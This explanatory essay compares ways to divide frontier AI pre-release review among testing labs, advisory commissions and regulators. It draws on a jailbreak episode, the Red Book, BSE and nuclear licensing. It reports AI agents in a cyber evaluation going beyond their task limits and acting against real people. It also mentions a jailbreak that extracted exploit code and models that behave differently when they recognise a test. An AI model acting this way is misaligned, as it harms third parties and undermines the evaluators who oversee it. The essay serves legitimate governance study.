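# Dividing AI safety work between a testing laboratory, an expert advisory commission and a deciding agency

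## The work to be divided and the three bodies

Pre-release review of frontier AI models takes place before a company (the developer) offers one of its most capable general-purpose models to customers. It involves testing the model, interpreting the results and deciding what the developer may do. One organisation can do all of this, or several can share it. A common arrangement divides such work among a testing laboratory, which measures; an advisory commission, whose appointed experts interpret the measurements and make recommendations; and an agency, which has legal power to permit, forbid or penalise. Nuclear and medicines regulators have used versions of this division for decades. For AI, the arrangements are only a few years old and still changing.

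### One model and seven jobs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that was good enough at finding software flaws to help attackers break into computer systems. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

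Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower workaround, prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a new classifier now blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's part as working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted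 in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The episode contains seven different jobs.

| Job | Question | Who did it for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | How much danger is too much, and what must a test show? | Nobody had agreed one for jailbreaks |
| Running the tests | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Anthropic, US and UK government testers, private organisations, later Amazon |
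| Interpreting the results | How likely and how bad is the harm they point to? | Anthropic and US officials, who disagreed |
| Recommending | What should the decider do? | No separate adviser appears in Anthropic's account |
| Deciding | May the developer release the model, and on what terms? | Anthropic at launch, the US government from 12 June |
| Enforcing | Does the developer comply, and what follows if it does not? | The US government, through export controls |
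| Investigating afterwards | What went wrong, and why? | Anthropic, Amazon and the government together |

Much of the damage here came from the lack of a standard. Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and it proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Even with such a scale, someone has to set the score at which a model is taken off the market. Testing can also start before a standard is settled. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, but Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official announcing them did not immediately say what metrics the government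 would use or how it would report results.

The two sides interpreted the evidence differently. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were imminent. CyberScoop also called it an oddity of the decision that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models already on sale and concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Another round of tests might not have settled the disagreement, since the officials seem to have worried about what would come next, while the company was measuring what the model added that week.

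Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the same distinction in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, between "fact generation" and "evidence analysis". The non-profit evaluator METR generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and analyses evidence when it reviews a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own model. Buck suspects that the skills differ so much that it isn't obvious that one organisation should do both. Other boundaries are less clear. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developing a test and conducting it sometimes overlap, so a body that only "runs" tests may in practice have a large say in what counts as passing.

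A recommendation goes beyond interpretation because it proposes what to do, but only the decision is binding. Whoever decides has to weigh the danger against things that no test of the model measures, such as what network defenders lose when a useful tool suddenly becomes unavailable. Regulators call estimating how likely and how bad a harm is "risk assessment", and deciding what to do about it "risk management".

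Investigation comes last and is easy to leave out of a plan. US transport has a separate body for it, the National Transportation Safety Board. The NTSB says it investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations. An AI investigator would face an access problem. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a developer examining its own system can look at the trained model and the data behind it, while an outside regulator who arrives after the event typically sees only the system's inputs and outputs unless the developer cooperates.

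### Laboratory, advisory commission, agency

A laboratory runs tests and reports measurements but has no power to permit or forbid. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, closely fits this description. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute is not a regulator, that its evaluations do not certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe", and that the developer decides whether to release a system. The institute itself has said that the science is too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

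An advisory commission is a group of appointed experts who interpret evidence and make recommendations. Its members may ask for more tests but do not normally run them, and the agency may reject their advice. The agency is the public body with legal power to set rules, grant permits, order corrections or impose penalties.

The two remaining jobs, setting the standard and conducting investigations, have no fixed assignment. A legislature, an agency or a technical standards body can set all or part of the standard, and either the agency or a separate board can investigate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that lawmakers define which risks and uses require testing, that standards bodies define what testers measure against, and that neither conduct the tests.

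A body's name often doesn't show which of these roles it has. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission both make binding decisions, so neither is an advisory commission. Journalists and researchers often call AI developers "labs", but a company that builds and sells a model is not a testing laboratory. The US government's testing body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and neither name includes the word "testing".

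Real bodies also combine several jobs. The US car-safety regulator crash-tests cars, analyses and publishes the data, and then prescribes national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board has no regulatory or enforcement powers, yet it hears appeals when the aviation regulator acts against a certificate holder. A body can also be only partly independent. Congress created the board as an independent agency in 1967, but it relied on the Department of Transportation for money and administrative support until a 1975 act ended that arrangement, according to *National Transportation Safety Board*.

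### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The tester chooses a set of tasks or conditions, runs the model through them, usually several times because its output varies, and scores the results. Evaluations measure capability (what the model can do), behaviour (what it tends to do when it has a choice), and how well its safeguards stop people from misusing it.

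The clearest example of a capability test is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which tested a predecessor of Mythos 5. The institute first used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then ran the model on a simulated corporate network where a full takeover takes 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

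These precise numbers are hard to interpret. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its skill with the industrial part remained unknown. Performance was also still climbing when the institute's computing budget for each attempt ran out, so a score of this kind depends partly on how much computing the tester allows.

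AI systems can show behaviour that evaluators were not testing for. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one of the institute's own cyber evaluations, in which AI agents went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access to mimic the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its internet controls and added live monitoring, and by 1 October 2026 it could resume most of its work. Running the tests is therefore hazardous, and whoever does it needs secure facilities as well as good scientists.

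The tester evaluates safeguards by attacking them and recording which attacks worked, how broadly, and how much effort they took. Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is evidence that one is hard to find, but it does not prove that none exists. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

### Testing from outside and from inside

How much an evaluation can reveal depends on the access the developer gives the tester. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into levels. At the lowest level, the tester has no access before release and can only test the commercial product once it is public, which is too late to prevent a bad launch.

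With black-box access, the tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does through the ordinary interface. The developer may also provide things such as the model's written reasoning or a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Such a version helps the tester tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. The tester can try only a small fraction of all possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones the tester thinks of.

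Grey-box access gives the tester partial access to the model's workings. The tester may see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which shows how close it came to producing a dangerous answer. The tester may also train the model further on chosen examples to draw out hidden abilities. White-box access lets the tester read and change all the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Testers have used it to find dangerous capabilities that testing by input and output missed.

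Each deeper level of access also gives the tester more information that could leak, and white-box access may give enough to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. The labels are not standard. Charnock and colleagues classify custom training as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions but to none of the model's internals. Saying that a laboratory had grey-box access therefore means little without a list of what it received.

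Testers also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

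### The basic arrangements

The simplest arrangement puts all the jobs in one body, roughly as in US car safety. It is fast because the people who write the rules can order exactly the test they need, and no information is lost in passing work between bodies. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the body fitted its measurements to a decision it had already made.

A second arrangement separates the laboratory from the agency. The laboratory can then publish its results independently of any decision, as the British and American testing bodies did for a Chinese model in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But the agency has to act on numbers it did not produce and may misread, and where no agency has a duty to act, a worrying result may lead to no action. The two bodies may also be less separate than they appear. The American testing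 body is part of the Commerce Department, which reviewed and lifted the controls on Fable 5.

An advisory commission separate from both the laboratory and the agency provides a written interpretation of the test results by people who neither ran the tests nor have to answer for the decision. Outsiders can then see which parts of the advice the agency followed. The drawbacks are another handover, more time, and a third body to blame when something goes wrong. Plans of this kind also tend to grow. Kalkar and colleagues, who want test findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", propose fifteen kinds of participant, including a fund administrator and an arbitration authority, and acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies do not yet exist.

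The last arrangement leaves the testing to the developer and has officials review the results. In American medicines regulation, for example, companies run the clinical trials and pay fees toward the review, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve the drug. A developer has the staff to run tests, knows the product and already has full access to it, but it also has a stake in the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for public testing partly on the grounds that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency.

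Hiring an outside evaluator only partly removes that stake, because an evaluator that wants the company to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. Experts at a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) added that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it.

A country can use different arrangements for different tests. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries and found that public bodies were most involved where the potential harm was severe and uncertain, the information sensitive and the checking expensive, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, where there are far more products and less danger, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and public bodies check the auditors. The paper describes who does what in each industry but does not measure whether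 these arrangements work. For AI, it suggests that public bodies take a direct part in the sensitive tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private evaluators under public oversight handle much of the black-box testing.

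## Where scientific assessment ends and the decision begins

All of these arrangements rely on the distinction between risk assessment and risk management. American chemical regulators and European food regulators both adopted it, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the two tasks need separate institutions.

### The Red Book

In the 1970s and early 1980s, US federal agencies made bitterly disputed decisions about substances that might cause cancer, including saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The evidence of harm was clear for a few chemicals but thin and indirect for many more, and scientists, companies and campaigners attacked how agencies estimated the risks. Congress asked for a study of whether someone other than the regulators should estimate the risks. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US national academies of science and engineering,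 published the resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, in 1983. Regulators usually call it the Red Book.

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government: Managing the Process* divides a risk assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a chemical causes a given illness, how the chance of illness changes with the dose, how much of the chemical people take in, and how large and how uncertain the resulting risk is. Risk management then combines these findings with engineering, economic, social and political considerations.

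Each step has gaps that the data cannot fill. A study may show what a chemical does at high doses, for example, when the public is exposed only to low ones, so the assessor has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the low-dose effects. That choice can involve policy as well as science. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to make them in advance, in written guidelines that allowed exceptions where the science justified them. According to a later National Academies text, the choice would otherwise fall to individual assessors, or to managers who already wanted to regulate a substance or leave it alone.

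The committee's first recommendation was that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. But it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. The basic problem was a shortage of data, which a new organisation would not fix. A new organisation would also respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and the agencies' own staff could lose their scientific competence. Finally, assessment would still involve policy choices. Separation "would simply move risk assessment policy into a different organization", which would then have to answer for those choices politically.

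The Red Book committee preferred to change procedures. Agencies would write out each assessment in full, with the reason for every choice between plausible methods. Standing panels of independent scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced its plans, because an agency that has published a proposed rule has in practice already decided to act. The panels' judgments would not bind the agency, but it would have to show that it had considered them properly. Panels could also examine decisions not to regulate, which might otherwise get no independent review. These panels would do the work of advisory commissions, so the Red Book supports independent advice even though it opposes separating assessment from the agency.

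The committee also found that a panel of scientists had produced a single assessment of formaldehyde that served several regulatory agencies. Other scientists accepted the assessment, but the agencies did not then take parallel action. The committee did not count this as a failure, since agencies often have good reasons to respond differently to the same risk.

The Red Book based its advice on modest evidence. The committee compared four agencies that differed in their laws, staff and history, found no clear advantage for any structure, and admitted that predicting the effects of a reorganisation was "unavoidably judgmental". It argued partly that moving established work would be disruptive. That argument is weaker for a country setting up AI oversight from scratch, although a separate body might still be slow to answer the regulator's questions.

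According to its own history, the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the Red Book's principles and still uses them. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), written by a later committee advising the agency, kept the 1983 concepts but placed them in a broader framework for decisions about risk. In that framework, officials and assessors first define the problem and identify possible responses, and the assessors then design a study to help choose among those responses.

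For AI, the agency would tell the laboratory which decisions are open before the laboratory picks its tests. If the choice is between a general release and a release to vetted customers, the agency needs to know how much the restriction would reduce the danger, which a general score for hacking ability does not measure. But early conversations also give officials a chance to steer the result, so the laboratory should publish the questions it received along with its answers.

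### BSE and the European Food Safety Authority

Europe created a separate institution after a crisis in which British ministers and their scientific advisers blurred their roles. BSE, or "mad cow disease", spread through British cattle in the 1980s, and some people who ate infected beef later developed a fatal brain disease, variant CJD. The government had insisted for years that beef was safe. The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by Lord Phillips, examined how officials handled the disease up to March 1996.

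Part of the BSE inquiry's criticism concerned the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a group of independent scientists that the government set up in 1990 to advise the agriculture and health ministries. According to the inquiry's report, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, SEAC ended up giving policy advice "on almost every decision" about BSE, partly against its members' wishes. In the House of Commons debate on the report, a speaker said that ministers and officials had tended to rely too heavily on scientific committees for policy advice (Hansard, 2001).

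Slaughterhouses had to remove cattle spinal cords, which could carry BSE. Members of SEAC, the British government's advisory committee on the disease, had watched a demonstration and believed that clean removal was easy. They advised that no further action was needed, because they thought no contamination was occurring. Officials at the agriculture ministry knew that some contamination was occurring, and they took the advice to mean that it didn't matter. If SEAC had stated its assumption next to its conclusion, the officials could have corrected it.

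The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* reported that the inquiry also found advisers had repeatedly softened their assessment of the risk for fear of alarming the public. Ministers should decide how to break bad news. If advisers soften the estimate instead, ministers no longer know what the advisers think the risk is. The inquiry did not want ministers to wait for proof either, since "uncertainty can justify action".

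The European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks from food. EFSA gives scientific opinions, and the European Commission, working with the member states, decides what to allow. According to the preamble, a scientific assessment cannot always supply everything a decision needs, and social, economic and ethical factors may also count. The regulation also requires EFSA, the Commission and the member states to cooperate so that risk assessment, management and communication fit together. Without this cooperation, assessors and decision-makers could misread each other, as SEAC and the ministry did.

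The American and European choices are compatible because European governments had an additional problem to solve. The Red Book committee considered whether separation would improve assessments and saw little reason to expect that it would. After BSE, European governments also had to persuade people that nobody was adjusting the science to protect the beef trade, and a separate body can help with that even if its estimates are no more accurate. But the Red Book's warning also applies to EFSA, whose scientists must choose between plausible methods when the data are insufficient, and so must answer for policy choices as well as scientific ones.

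### One test result, three decisions

An invented example shows how far an assessment can go before somebody has to make a value judgment. Suppose experts estimate a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that the laboratory's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, which makes 170 flags, and 80 out of 170 is about 47%. It passes the other 20 dangerous models along with 810 safe ones, and 20 out of 830 is about 2.4%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers:

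P(dangerous, given a flag) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

A flagged model is therefore still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, because safe models are much more common overall.

The agency now has to decide whether to delay the release. Call the harm from releasing a dangerous model H and the harm from delay C, including whatever users lose by waiting. Assume for simplicity that delay completely prevents H and that C is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, the expected harm is p × H from releasing it and C from delaying it. Delay is better when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H.

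| Cost of delay divided by harm | After a flag (47%) | After a pass (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Delay | Delay |
| 0.05 | Delay | Release |
| 0.5 | Release | Release |

A ratio of 0.02 means that a successful attack would be fifty times as bad as a month without a useful tool, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it would be only twice as bad. Three agencies could accept all of the laboratory's numbers and still choose three different policies because they disagree about this ratio. At the highest and lowest ratios, the test result doesn't affect the decision, so the agency could have skipped the test.

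Delay may also prevent only some of the harm, for instance because another developer soon releases a similar model. If delay prevents half the harm, the threshold doubles. The agency with a ratio of 0.02 would then delay only if the probability of harm were above 4%, and would release the model if it passed the test.

Suppose instead that the test catches only 40% of dangerous models and still wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It passes 60 of the 100 dangerous models and the same 810 safe ones, so the chance of danger after a pass is 60 out of 870, or 6.9%. The agency with a ratio of 0.05 should now delay the model, although it released the model after a pass from the better test. The laboratory reports "pass" in both cases. Unless it also reports what share of dangerous models and what share of safe ones the test flags, the agency cannot tell whether to release the model or delay it.

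The gap between the two tests can be measured as expected loss. If the harm is 100 and the loss from a delay is 5, an agency with no test does best to delay every model, losing 5 on each. With the better test, it delays the 17% of models that are flagged, for an average loss of 0.85 across all models. Releasing the rest adds an expected harm of 2, for a total of 2.85. With the weaker test, the agency still does best to delay every model and lose 5 on each, so that test is worth nothing to it.

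The laboratory may not know its catch rate well. To measure it, testers need models that they already know to be dangerous, and a model that recognises a test and behaves differently can lower the rate without anyone noticing. The laboratory might be able to report only that the test catches between 40% and 80% of dangerous models. The chance of danger after a pass would then lie between 2.4% and 6.9%. If the agency's threshold is 5%, that range is too wide to settle the decision, and measuring the catch rate more precisely could help more than running the test again.

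### Questions that science cannot settle

The example treats the 10% and the 80% as facts that somebody can look up. But in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg pointed out that science cannot answer many of the factual questions in public policy, even though they can be stated in scientific language. He called these questions "trans-scientific".

One of his examples was the effect of low doses of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses suggested that a dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setting bodies accepted for people, would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated it at around one in ten million per reactor per year by combining the failure rates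 of individual parts, but nobody could prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail, or check the estimate by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to break an AI safeguard and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to one in a million, they would need about three million failed attempts. Even then, the figure would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried, and real attackers look for methods that the testers missed.

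Weinberg also had in mind questions about what particular people will do, which social science predicts poorly, and questions about what is worth doing, which are a matter of values. He advised first answering everything that science can answer. Any remaining factual dispute should go to a formal hearing, where the opposing sides question each other before a board with the power to decide, as in US reactor licensing at the time. Choices between values should go to politics. He acknowledged a concern that members of the public come to such hearings less well informed than the company applying for the licence, so it is important that the agency's own staff examine the application closely beforehand.

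A letter to the journal that published his article, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed a further distinction between questions science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet. Both kinds arise in AI testing. A laboratory can improve its estimate of a catch rate with more money and time, but it cannot run a controlled experiment on how a hostile government will use a model next year.

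Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology policy, made a more basic objection in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of how scientific advisers shape US federal policy. She concluded that no boundary between science and policy exists beforehand. As she later summarised the argument, advisers and officials create the boundary as they give and receive advice. In an article on cancer-causing chemicals, she argued that scientists, officials and interest groups all have a stake in where it is drawn. Whoever gets a question classed as "science" gains the right to answer it, and she counted "trans-science" and the split between risk assessment and risk management among the terms that people fight over in this way.

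The invented test illustrates her point. When the laboratory chooses the mark at which it flags a model, it trades missed dangers against false alarms before the agency has seen a result. Suppose it sets a stricter mark, so that the test catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags 40% of safe ones. A model that passes now has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. The agency with a ratio of 0.02, which had to delay every model when the old mark was used, can now release those that pass. But the test now flags 45.5% of all models, up from 17%, and about four in five of the flagged models are safe.

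Choosing what to test also involves values. A laboratory that spends its whole budget on testing for hacking and none on testing how a model treats distressed users has ranked those harms, even if nobody asked it to. An agency therefore cannot remove value judgments from a decision by sending it to a laboratory. The measurements themselves are still not arbitrary, since an 80% catch rate differs from a 40% one whatever anyone values.

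### Who has to justify which choice

These objections show that facts and values can't be neatly separated. The work can still be divided according to who has to justify each choice. Nobody needs to settle whether a pass mark is science or policy, as long as one body is responsible for it and has to give its reasons. The Red Book's written assessments work this way, because they state the basis for each choice and leave it open to challenge.

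In the example, the laboratory would justify its tasks, the effort it put into them and its estimates of the test's error rates. It could also report results at several pass marks, so that the agency could choose the one that suits its view of the costs. The advisory commission would justify the starting figure of 10% and any claim that success on a simulated network carries over to real ones. The agency would justify the ratio of cost to harm and the decision that follows from it, including any decision to reject the commission's advice.

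Under such a rule, SEAC would have had to write down its assumption that slaughterhouses were removing spinal cords cleanly, and the agriculture ministry would have had to give its own reasons for doing nothing more. In the dispute over Fable 5, US officials would have had to state their forecast of worse jailbreaks separately from their reasons for using export controls. Anthropic could then have challenged the forecast with evidence, and the government would still have had to defend its choice of remedy.

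Jasanoff's point still applies to the list of who justifies what, because somebody has to write it, and developers, scientists and officials will all argue for a version that suits them. But they can argue about it before any results arrive, when they do not yet know which model the rules will help or hurt.

Even when advisers have to justify their choices, they can make the agency's decision for it while appearing only to estimate a probability. Advisers who privately want a model delayed could raise their starting estimate of danger from 10% to 30%. A pass on the original test would then leave an 8.7% chance of danger, enough for an agency with a 5% threshold to delay the release. If the advisers have to publish their reasons for the 30%, other experts can challenge the figure, but only if they can see the evidence behind it.

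## How nuclear regulators divide testing, advice and licensing

Since 1957, US law has required the government's reactor advisers to publish their reports. Congress added this requirement after a federal agency approved a reactor near Detroit and withheld its own experts' doubts about it.

### The Fermi dispute and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1947 it set up a panel of scientists to review reactor hazards. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the panel, later compared it to a traffic cop, unpopular but necessary. In 1953 the AEC merged this panel with another, on where to build reactors, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

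*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes the dispute over the Fermi reactor, a sodium-cooled design that a group of electricity companies applied to build in Michigan in January 1956. The advisory committee told the AEC privately that it lacked the information to say whether the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray passed this on to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC offered Congress the advisory committee's report only if it stayed confidential, and the congressional committee rejected that condition. The AEC also turned down a request for the report from Michigan's governor. In August it voted three to one to let construction begin, with Murray against.

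The AEC took some account of its advisers. The company agreed to run tests and had to resolve the safety questions before it could get an operating licence. But outsiders couldn't judge whether those conditions met the committee's concerns, and refusing a licence would be harder once the reactor was built. The plant started up in 1963. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The advisers had said only that they could not yet tell whether the reactor would be safe, so the accident doesn't prove them right.

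The AEC argued that advisers would be less candid if the public could read their reports. Congressional staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings for that reason, and that published reports would help people question witnesses at hearings. The softened BSE estimates in Britain later showed that the AEC's worry had some basis. But secrecy had let the AEC approve the reactor without explaining publicly how it had dealt with the advice.

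The 1957 law made the committee permanent and required it to review every application for a commercial power reactor. It also made the committee's reports public, except for classified material. The AEC continued to appoint the members, up to 15 of them, for four-year terms.

The AEC's conflict of interest lasted much longer. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners still oversaw both promotion and regulation. Congress split the agency in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The advisory committee moved to the NRC intact, according to the NRC. The United States had public expert advice on reactors 17 years before it had a separate regulator.

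### One reactor application

Kairos Power obtained a construction permit in 2023 for Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. The company's application shows how the American system divides testing, advice and licensing.

The applicant has to make the case for safety. Kairos submitted an analysis of the design, the site and the accidents that might happen there. NRC staff first check that an application is complete enough to review, then compare it with the regulations and ask for whatever is missing.

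The staff can also run their own calculations, often with computer programs from the national laboratories. SCALE, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calculates which radioactive materials build up in the fuel. MELCOR, from Sandia National Laboratories, simulates how an accident would unfold and how much of that material would escape. The laboratories do this work under contract and have no say over the licence. They do have some interest in the outcome, since they belong to the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power. Idaho National Laboratory has proposed repealing the legal requirement for the advisory committee to review each new power reactor.

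The staff then send a draft safety evaluation to the advisory committee. The committee looks at the plant as a whole, while the staff mainly work through the rules one by one. For Hermes, a subcommittee met five times for about 53 hours in total. The full committee recommended the permit and listed the new features that Kairos would have to deal with when it applied for an operating licence.

If the committee recommends changes, the staff must state in a published reply what they will change or why they disagree. This duty to give reasons falls first on the staff, and the commissioners later settle any dispute that remains.

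After the final safety evaluation and a separate environmental review, the application goes to a hearing. A licensing board usually hears any objections from people with a stake in the project. The commissioners also examine whether the staff's review was adequate, then vote. Even then, a construction permit does not allow the company to operate the reactor.

| Body | What it contributes | What it can stop |
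|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The design and the safety analysis | It can withdraw its application |
| NRC staff | Review of the analysis against the rules | They can reject an incomplete application or recommend refusal |
| National laboratories | Computer programs, calculations and experiments | Nothing |
| Advisory committee | A public letter on safety | Nothing, though the law requires its review of new power reactors |
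| Licensing board | Rulings on objections | It can block a licence or add conditions, but the commissioners can overrule it |
| The NRC's commissioners | The final vote | They can refuse a licence or order a reactor to shut down |

The advisory committee can still have a large effect on a design. Between 2016 and 2020 it discussed a new reactor from the company NuScale at 40 meetings and wrote 27 reports. It concluded that NuScale could build and run the reactor safely, but listed several unresolved problems. One was that water low in boron, which absorbs neutrons, might collect in the reactor and restart the chain reaction. In its next application, NuScale changed the design to address the problems.

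In its 2023 report, the committee said that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part. That rate is weak evidence of how much safer the reactors became, and a committee that recommended only what the staff would accept could achieve the same rate. In many cases, the committee recommends no action. Of the six early site permits the NRC has issued since 2000, it recommended action on only one, asking for a clearer account of the danger from explosions on passing river traffic.

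The committee cost $5.4 million in 2023 and produced 22 reports. Its 12 part-time members received about $70,000 each on average, while nearly three-quarters of the money went to permanent staff. Bowen and colleagues estimate that its reviews accounted for roughly 3% to 11% of licensing time. Those figures exclude the time companies and NRC staff spend preparing for the committee, which may cost as much as the committee itself.

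Applicants and plant owners pay for most of the system. Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, and applicants pay by the hour for staff reviews. The NRC's general budget covers the advisory committee's costs, so no applicant pays the committee directly for a letter.

The NRC continues to oversee reactors once they are running. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two per site. They work there full time, can look around without notice, and eventually move to another site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They report problems to the NRC but cannot close a plant on their own.

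Even inspectors on site can miss serious damage. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but the agency agreed to let it run until February. The inspection revealed that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Promoting nuclear power was not the NRC's job, but its inspector general later concluded that it had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the cost to the owner.

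### Experts inside or outside the regulator

Some countries have given more of the technical work to a technical support organisation, a scientific body that supplies analysis to the regulator but makes no licensing decisions. Japan and France each had one and later merged it into its regulator, for different reasons.

Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), carried out inspections and safety analysis for the regulator. A parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator had been too close to the power companies and lacked expertise of its own. Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and merged JNES into it in March 2014 to put technical staff in the same agency as the decision-makers, as the Red Book committee had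 recommended for American agencies.

In France, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) made regulatory decisions, while the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) did research and gave ASN technical opinions. Standing groups of experts also advised ASN, so France had something close to a laboratory, an advisory commission and a deciding agency. IRSN published its opinions, which let outsiders compare them with ASN's decisions.

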